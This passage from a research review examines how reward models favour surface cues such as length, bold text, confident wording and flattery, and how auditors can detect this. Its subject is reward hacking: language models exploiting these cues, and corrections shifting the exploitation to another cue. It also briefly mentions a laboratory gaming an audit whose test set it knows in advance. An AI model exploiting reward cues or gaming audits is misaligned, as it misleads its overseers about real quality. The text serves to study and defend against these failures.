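The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confident answers caused the rise. A penalty this large may instead have damaged the model's ability to answer freely. The experiment is good evidence that a length correction can have harmful side effects, but weaker evidence that optimisation shifted to confidence in particular.

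A second experiment used best-of-64 sampling to test the locally weighted regression described earlier. The regression removes nearly all the length correlation in pooled data, but not among answers to the same prompt, where it sometimes reversed the bias or made it stronger. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on AlpacaEval, the correlation went from +0.065 to -0.138. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on GSM8K, it rose from +0.030 to +0.146, and the accuracy of the chosen answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. These results don't show that another cue replaced length, because the experiment measured no cue other than length.

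Length and sycophancy do seem to be linked. In 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A preference for short answers could therefore favour sycophancy. But sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment, so correcting one cue doesn't necessarily shift another that is correlated with it.

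### The proposed remedy

Lamparth and colleagues propose a way to check corrections, but it doesn't itself prevent substitution. Under this proposal, developers would use the corrected reward for best-of-N sampling or a short run of reinforcement learning, then compare the resulting answers with those from the original reward. They would report true quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeat the test with a second, unrelated language model.

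A second theorem states that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly, since the same measurements define the outcomes. The theorem also covers only the cues someone thought to measure.

If quality falls, developers should try weaker versions of the correction. If subtracting the full length effect makes answers worse but subtracting half of it makes them better, the full correction was too strong. If every strength makes answers worse, length probably carried useful information that the correction removed.

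All of this requires a measure of true quality. TriviaQA questions have correct answers, but choices between moral or social values usually don't. Developers could still measure whether a correction changes how often a model takes each side, but they couldn't tell from that alone whether its judgment had improved.

### Do the other methods avoid substitution?

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting preference training and found that none had enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, with some of that evidence coming from the researchers' own re-tests. Twelve reported better language models but didn't measure enough other cues, and the remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the trained model's quality.

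Kim and colleagues' counterfactual pairs are among the twelve, as is FiMi-RM. The work that introduced ALBM is among the five because balancing the data made answers worse, but the evidence for ALBM itself has the same gap as the twelve. All three methods made answers shorter, and a judge preferred them more often. The answers may also have become more confident or more flattering, and a judge biased toward confidence could have rewarded that. ALBM reduces the separate risk of overcorrection by keeping length where the prompt calls for it, but its design does not stop a language model from exploiting another cue.

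The evaluation of CROME, another method in the survey, did measure a possible side effect. In best-of-N sampling, CROME's reward model picked refusals to harmless prompts 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than the uncorrected model. The increase was small but appeared at every number of candidates tested.

*BiasReducer*, which the survey doesn't include, has better evidence than most. Qwen3-4B had a sycophancy rating of 0.04 after training on the edited reward, compared with 0.08 after training on the original, and its answers were shorter and better. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, sycophancy fell from 0.11 to 0.03 while quality stayed at about 4.0. The method can correct length and sycophancy together, so it is less likely to be simply reducing one by increasing the other. But the main tests don't report the trained models' confidence or factual accuracy, the two measures that got worse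 in the GRPO experiment.

### Does training change early layers or only how later layers use them?

None of these studies reports whether early layers encode length or formatting differently after the correction. *BiasReducer* can't change those layers, because it edits only the reward direction.

Full retraining could change the early layers, but reducing the loss doesn't require much change there. When a training pair holds content fixed and varies length, the model can reduce its loss by giving length less weight near the end of the network, even if earlier layers still encode it.

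Kim and colleagues found that LoRA training left the bias towards longer answers unchanged, while full training removed it. LoRA could adjust the inside of the network through its added weights, but the reward direction stayed frozen, whereas full training could change both. Much of the reliance on length may lie in the reward direction, or LoRA may simply have changed the network too little. Training all the other weights with the reward direction frozen would help to separate these explanations.

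Some methods target internal representations directly. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) penalizes the model during training when its representations differ systematically between answers with and without a spurious property. In sentiment tests, this lowered bias in the trained language models. But Lamparth and colleagues note that the condition the penalty enforces is necessary but not sufficient for ignoring the property. One version also lowered accuracy on film reviews by up to 21 points, possibly because of a failed run.

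Circuit-Aware Reward Training, a 2025 proposal, would go further by identifying the groups of components responsible for a reward model's failures and using them to choose extra training data and penalties. It focuses mainly on rare situations, though the same approach could target surface cues. The proposal is theoretical, and no one appears to have trained a reward model this way. It would also need a reliable way to find the responsible components, and the patching results from early layers show that such a search can easily pick out components that every judgment needs.

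Erasing information about length or formatting from the early layers would probably be a mistake, even if it were possible. A reward model needs an answer's length to judge whether it followed a request for 50 words, and it needs to detect Markdown to judge whether it followed a request for a table. ALBM can restore length information where it is useful, but only because the network still encodes it.

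Leaving the encoding in place is also risky, because a small change to the last weights could bring the bias back if a developer later trains the corrected model on new preference data in which longer answers win more often. None of the studies tested how well its correction survives further training.

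## How can an audit find this dependence?

An auditor who can only submit answers to the reward model and read its scores can still measure whether bold text raises them. Tracing that effect through the network requires access to the weights. Learning whether the effect matters in practice requires using the reward model to choose answers or train a language model.

### Matched pairs and a check on the pairs

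*Alignment Tampering* (2026) gives a simple example of an audit that uses only a model's scores. The researchers suspected that a reward model favoured answers containing the word "AI". They had GPT-4.1-mini write two answers with similar content to each of 1,000 prompts, one with the word and one without. The answers with "AI" scored 5.84 on average, against 5.23 for the others, and scored higher in 76.9% of the pairs.

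The answers with "AI" might also have been better in some other way. Four reward models from other developers more often preferred the answers without the word, which is some evidence against this. Running the same pairs through several reward models takes little effort and helps distinguish a fault in one model from a flaw in the pairs. It can't expose a bias that all the models share, such as the preference for rich formatting that appeared in every model tested on RM-Bench.

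*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to twelve biases. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers seven cues in the answer's style (such as length, formatting, citations and confident wording), two in the surrounding text, the position of the answer, and mentions of gender or race. The paper distinguishes these biases from ordinary errors, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36. A judge shows bias if, for example, it rejects the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9 but accepts the same claim when it begins with "Undoubtedly".

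For each bias, they sampled 500 comparisons that people had already labelled, then had the cue inserted. A strong language model checked the results, and they discarded pairs in which the insertion had reversed which answer was better. The bias measure covers only comparisons that the judge got right before the insertion. This keeps the judge's mistakes on the original comparisons from counting as bias, but random changes in its verdicts still count. A judge that chose at random would get about half of the original comparisons right, and about half of those verdicts would change after the insertion, so it would appear strongly biased towards every cue. Rewriting the same answers without adding a cue would show how many verdicts change anyway.

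In most of the published examples, the cue is in the worse answer. A judge that penalised confident wording wherever it occurred would therefore do well on these examples, although it would also penalise correct answers for being confident. To catch this, an auditor should insert the cue into the better answer too.

### How one pair produces an infinite effect

Small samples can make a matched-pair test look far more conclusive than it is. The scan for five biases in Nadaf's library reports Cohen's d, which is the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means the model scores the answer with the cue higher on average.

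| Cue | Skywork | ArmoRM | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | -1.13 | -0.02 | 3 |
| Confidence | -2.08 | +2.40 | 2 |
| Formatting | -0.95 | +0.91 | 2 |
| Sycophancy | -5.82 | -11.92 | 2 |
| Repetition | infinite | infinite | 1 |

With two pairs, the size of d depends mostly on how similar the two results happen to be, so -11.92 is less impressive than it looks, even though psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large. If a cue shifts the score by 0.5 in one pair and 0.6 in the other, the average is 0.55, the standard deviation is 0.07 and d is 7.8. If the shifts are 0.1 and 1.0, the average is the same but d is only 0.9. A single pair has no spread, so the calculation divides by zero.

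Even the direction of an effect is weak evidence here, because two pairs would agree on it half the time if the cue had no consistent effect. Skywork appears to penalise formatting in the scan, but an earlier version of the model did much better on Liu and colleagues' RM-Bench benchmark when the correct answer had the richer style. Nadaf describes the small built-in sets as diagnostic rather than statistical, and recommends using 10 to 30 times as many examples and reporting confidence intervals.

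### RewardExplainer: explanations that an edit can test

A list of cues can't reveal a bias that isn't on it. Shinoda and colleagues say it is unclear how well their method would work beyond the five cues they chose in advance. To find such biases, *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose explanations for a reward model's scores. The paper calls these explanations "mechanisms", but each describes a property of the answers, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity", rather than a part of the network.

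The training has two stages. In the first, GPT-4o wrote explanations for 4,825 pairs of answers that the reward model had scored, and a smaller model learned to imitate them. In the second, the smaller model proposed several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, and GPT-5.4-mini tested them by editing the answers:

1. It looked for short phrases that showed the behaviour in each answer. The test continued only if the behaviour was clear in the higher-scoring answer and missing or much weaker in the other.
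2. It added the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, changing as little else as possible. The score should rise.
3. It removed the behaviour from the higher-scoring answer. The score should fall.

An explanation passed if both scores moved as predicted. The researchers then used DPO to make the explainer more likely to produce explanations that pass. The trained explainer can explain a new pair in one step, without any edits.

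One prompt asked which of a cheetah, an elephant and a rabbit are predators and which are prey. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored a labelled list at 5.125 and a plain sentence at 1.445. Adding labels to the sentence raised its score by 1.211, and removing them from the list lowered its score by 0.781, so the explanation that labels raise the score passed this test.

He and colleagues tested the explainer on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three explanations per pair. They also measured whether another language model could tell from an explanation alone which answer had scored higher. These are the results for the smallest explainer, Qwen3-4B, in %:

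| Reward model | Both edits work: GPT-4o | Both edits work: before feedback | Both edits work: after feedback | Correct predictions: GPT-4o | Correct predictions: after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 35.6 | 32.3 | 48.4 | 74.6 | 91.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0 | 27.1 | 41.4 | 79.2 | 86.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1 | 38.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 86.8 |

Learning from the edits helped. With larger explainers included, both edits worked for 38 to 48% of explanations, and predictions were correct for 82 to 92%. Auditors can't rely on correct predictions alone, because an explanation can point to the higher-scoring answer without identifying what raised its score, just as a probe can read a cue that the network does not use.

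The test is also lenient because it counts any movement in the right direction, so a rise of 0.01 passes as easily as a rise of 2. He and colleagues rated the quality of random edits as poor, but they don't report how often random edits would have moved both scores in the right direction. Without that figure, it is hard to know how far 48% is above chance.

Some successful edits also changed more than the explanation describes. The lower-scoring answer to "Why can cattle fly?" rambled about wings and contradicted itself. To make it answer the question directly, the editing model added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.297 to 3.031. But the edit also gave the answer a clear and correct conclusion, which is a good reason for a higher score. In another case, the edit was supposed to add a reference to the source, but it also corrected "FM system" to "FM systems".

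A pair of wrong answers gives cleaner evidence of a bias, because correctness can't explain a gap between their scores. The solution to 2v - 24 + 26 = 0 is v = -1, but one answer worked through several steps to v = 24, and another simply stated v = 4. RM-Mistral-7B scored the first answer 4.812 and the second 2.391. Removing the step-by-step explanation from the first lowered its score by 3.586, and adding one to the second raised its score by 1.312.

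### From explanations to biases

An explanation that passes both edits may describe good judgment rather than a bias, so He and colleagues kept only explanations from pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. GPT-5.5 condensed the remaining explanations, from 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, into six habits: padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, broadening the topic, assertive wording, and adding precise statements of uncertainty.

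Fifty pairs is a small sample, because only those on which the model and people disagree count. If they disagreed on 30% of the pairs, the six habits would come from 15 pairs. The list includes both assertive wording and statements of uncertainty, which partly conflict. The model may favour each in different contexts, but showing that would take a larger sample. He and colleagues describe a related method by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in which language models repeatedly propose and check hypotheses about biases.

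The researchers also inserted the habits into losing answers and trained the reward models on these answers mixed with ordinary preference data. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same total amount of ordinary data. FsfairX's score on JudgeBiasBench rose from 62.6% to 70.4% with the targeted data and to 65.1% with ordinary data alone. RM-Mistral-7B's score rose from 69.0% to 74.5% and 70.1%, respectively, while the Skywork model's barely changed. On RewardHackBench, a similar test, ordinary data alone produced 60 to 71% of each model's improvement. An auditor who compared the models only with their versions from before this training would have credited much of that improvement to training against the discovered biases.

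The targeted data may also teach a new bias. In these pairs, the habit appears only in the rejected answer, so a model can reduce its loss by penalising polished or assertive language everywhere. JudgeBiasBench also places its cues mostly in worse answers, so it would not reveal this.

### What sparse autoencoders find in reward models

An auditor with the weights can look for features that respond to a cue and then change them. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, did this for safety. They trained small reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations three-quarters of the way through each network. For each feature, they added up its activations over all preferred answers (h⁺) and all rejected answers (h⁻), and calculated

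s = (h⁺ - h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where the constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. A feature with totals of 300 and 100 and a C of 100 gets 0.4. GPT-4o then rated how closely the top features related to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the highest rating.

They used these features to pick out the training pairs that taught safety most strongly, reversed the labels of those pairs, and trained a new reward model. For the 1-billion-parameter model, reversing 5% of the labels gave these accuracies on RewardBench (in %):

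| How the reversed pairs were chosen | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Largest gap in score | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing those labels damaged judgments of safety but not of chat, so the features identify safety data precisely. Removing the 4% of pairs that the features ranked lowest raised safety accuracy to 94.2%. But because these experiments changed the training data and not the features, they show only that the features encode something about safety, and leave open whether the original reward model used them.

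Shi and colleagues tested this more directly in a small experiment that multiplied one feature's activation by five. The scores of preferred answers rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. If the score changes in proportion to the activation, the feature normally adds about 0.26 points to these safety answers. The near-zero chat result is weaker evidence because the feature may be inactive in chat, and multiplying zero by five still gives zero. The experiment also didn't compare this feature with others that are active on safety prompts.

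SAFER would need changes before it could find surface cues. By design, its filter removes features that separate preferred from rejected answers but seem unrelated to safety. An auditor looking for a formatting bias should examine those features. Even a feature rated as relevant may track style. One such feature responds to refusals of illegal requests, and many of those refusals open with stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request". Comparing the feature's response to stock refusals with its response to refusals worded differently would show whether it depends on the phrase.

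The choice of layer matters less than one might expect. When Shi and colleagues took features from layer 4 of 16 instead of layer 12, reversing 5% of the labels still lowered safety accuracy to 80.1%. Early layers contain usable information about safety as well as punctuation. This is another reason not to treat an early feature as superficial.

### A reward model with readable parts

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the scoring itself. Their model, SARM, runs the first half of a language model, splits the activation at the last token into features, and discards the remaining layers. The score is a weighted sum:

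r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + ...,

where z is a feature's activation and w its learned weight. Only 192 features are active for any answer in the largest version, so an auditor can list everything that contributed to a score. This didn't reduce accuracy. That version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model nearly twice its size.

The list is only as informative as its labels, which GPT-4o wrote after reading passages that activated each feature. Feature 60427, labelled "ethical considerations", has a positive weight, but one of the passages shown for it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Another positively weighted feature, labelled "general advice", responds to a passage ending in "Happy reading!" These features may partly reward a polite closing line, which is as much a surface cue as bold text. An auditor could delete the closing line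 and see whether each feature's contribution disappears.

Zhang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the last token of each sentence because they wanted abstract meaning "instead of surface-level token patterns". A cue without its own feature can still affect the score by changing the activations of other features, so SARM may respond to bold text even if it has no feature labelled "bold text".

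Zhang and colleagues also read features from different depths of a 28-layer model. The version that stopped at layer 7 scored 36.2 on RewardBench 2, while those that stopped at layers 14 and 21 scored 62.5 and 64.2. Each version was trained on the layers it kept, so the seven-layer version had a chance to adapt. This is fairly good evidence that the first quarter of this network can't support most of the judgments the benchmark requires, although the shorter versions also have fewer parameters. It doesn't show how much a complete model relies on surface cues from those layers, and the researchers did not test whether the seven-layer version relied on style more than the others.

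### Directions for preferences and concepts

Probes for preferences need a control too, because they can partly detect a text's topic, as Gilg and colleagues found. An auditor who finds a direction for "prefers this answer" should check that it is not simply a direction for the topic.

Nadaf's library searches for directions for concepts such as verbosity or confidence by comparing activations for contrasting answers. It then adds each direction to the residual stream in varying amounts and measures the change in score. For Skywork, the score rose by about 1.00 points per unit for agreement, 0.91 for verbosity, 0.77 for confidence and 0.71 for hedging.

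These results are hard to reconcile with the bias scan, in which the same model penalised sycophancy, length and confidence. Confidence and hedging also both raised the score, which is odd. All six directions that Nadaf tested point partly along the reward direction, so they may share a general component of answer quality. The six effects are also almost exactly proportional to each direction's cosine similarity with the reward direction, at 2.8 to 2.9 times that value. That would happen if the library added the directions near the end of the network, where little processing remains. The intervention would then largely repeat the alignment measurement instead of testing it.

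### When a labelled rating looks valid on one dataset and not another

Some reward models, such as ArmoRM, produce named ratings. ArmoRM has 19, including helpfulness, safety and verbosity, but the safety rating may not measure safety. An auditor can check whether a rating is higher for the answer that people preferred, though the result depends heavily on the data.

If the verbosity rating measured length perfectly, it would still agree with people's choices only about half the time on the HH-RLHF pairs that Kirin examined, because people chose the longer reply in about 52% of them. On pairs where one answer is clearly wordier and the two are otherwise equal, the same rating would be right almost every time. An auditor who used only the HH-RLHF pairs would wrongly conclude that the verbosity label was false, because those pairs record which answer people preferred rather than which was wordier.

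A rating can also do well on a specialised dataset without measuring the intended quality. If all the safe answers in the dataset are refusals, a rating that detects refusal phrases will appear to measure safety very well. Auditors should also test such a rating on harmless requests, where a refusal is the worse answer, and on unsafe answers that begin like refusals. When several ratings rise together, they should include pairs of answers that differ in one quality at a time, to show whether the safety rating responds to safety or to good answers in general.

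### A worked audit for bold text

A full audit of one cue combines these methods. The example below, in which all numbers are invented, shows how to measure a reward model's dependence on bold text.

The auditor takes 1,000 answers with bold phrases and uses a program to make two more versions of each, one with the asterisks deleted and one with the same number of asterisks around randomly chosen words. The original answers score an average of 0.40 points higher than the plain ones (standard deviation 1.0, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.46). A difference in content can't be the cause, because the words are the same. The version with randomly placed bold scores 0.35 points higher than the plain one, which rules out helpful emphasis as the main reason.

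Whether a 0.40-point bonus for bold text matters depends on the usual gap between competing answers' scores. Suppose the gaps in ordinary comparisons follow an exponential distribution with an average of 4 points. Adding bold to the losing answer would then reverse about 10% of verdicts. If the average gap were only 1 point between answers that favour individual freedom and answers that favour the welfare of the group, the same bonus would reverse about 33%. Comparing the bonus with the gaps therefore shows where it reverses the most verdicts, and why it can't be dismissed for being small on average.

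Next, the auditor uses half of the answers to search every layer for features that respond to bold and affect the score. The search finds ten, seven of them in the first four layers. The auditor keeps the other half of the answers for testing, to rule out features that only happened to fit the first half. The search doesn't show that the ten features cause the bonus, and their depth is little evidence of where the network computes how much to reward bold.

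The auditor then subtracts only the contribution of these features. As a control, the auditor does the same with ten random features that are equally active in the same layers.

| Measurement (invented numbers) | No edit | Bold features removed | Random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained from bold | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Correct answer's lead over a wrong one | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
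| Points gained from a bulleted list | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Points lost by hedging | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Best-of-64 winners with bold | 61% | 45% | 60% |
| Best-of-64 winners that are correct | 71% | 72% | 71% |

Removing the bold features eliminates 70% of the bonus, while removing random features does almost nothing, so general damage doesn't explain the drop. Controls in activation patching serve the same purpose. The correct answer's lead barely changes, so the bold features don't mainly carry information about accuracy. If the lead had dropped to 2 points, the edit would have removed useful judgment along with the bias.

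The effects of lists and hedging also stay nearly the same. If the bonus for lists had risen to 0.60, the edit would have made another cue more influential. Fein and colleagues ran a broader check of this kind by retesting their edited model on a general benchmark.

Finally, the auditor has a language model write 64 answers to each of 500 new prompts and compares the answers that the original and edited reward models rank first. In this example, 42% of all the answers contain bold text, compared with 61% of the original model's top-ranked answers and 45% of the edited model's. This shows that the effect is not limited to artificial pairs. Lamparth and colleagues warn that correcting one cue can shift another, so the auditor should also measure the length, confidence and flattery of the top-ranked answers, and repeat the test with a second language model.

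Best-of-N sampling can only choose among answers the language model already writes. Reinforcement learning can move the model towards answers that were rare at first, perhaps with every second phrase in bold, so passing the audit's last step doesn't guarantee that the trained model will be free of the habit. The audit would also have to be repeated for each new cue. Testing 40 harmless cues at the usual 5% significance level should produce about two false positives, which is a good reason to confirm each finding on new answers.

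### Reward models that outsiders can't examine

Nearly all the evidence about how reward models work internally comes from openly available ones, most of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Nadaf points out that tools that need a model's weights can't examine the proprietary reward models that leading laboratories use in training. Outsiders usually can't get scores from these models either, so they can't run even the first step of the audit above.

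Auditors can study the finished chatbot, but its habits can have several causes. A chatbot might use a lot of bold text because a reward model gave it higher scores, because the example answers in its training contained it, or because its developer instructed it to. Comparing the model's word probabilities before and after preference training would help to separate these causes, since the change reflects what the training rewarded. That requires access to both versions, and developers of closed models seldom offer the earlier one.

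Much of the audit doesn't require publishing weights. An outside auditor could submit matched pairs and receive only the scores, which would be enough to measure the bonus for bold text and compare it with ordinary score gaps. To test the internal features, the laboratory could run the auditor's code on its own computers and release the resulting table. The auditor would need to choose the pairs and the random controls, because a laboratory that knew the test set in advance could correct the model for those examples alone.
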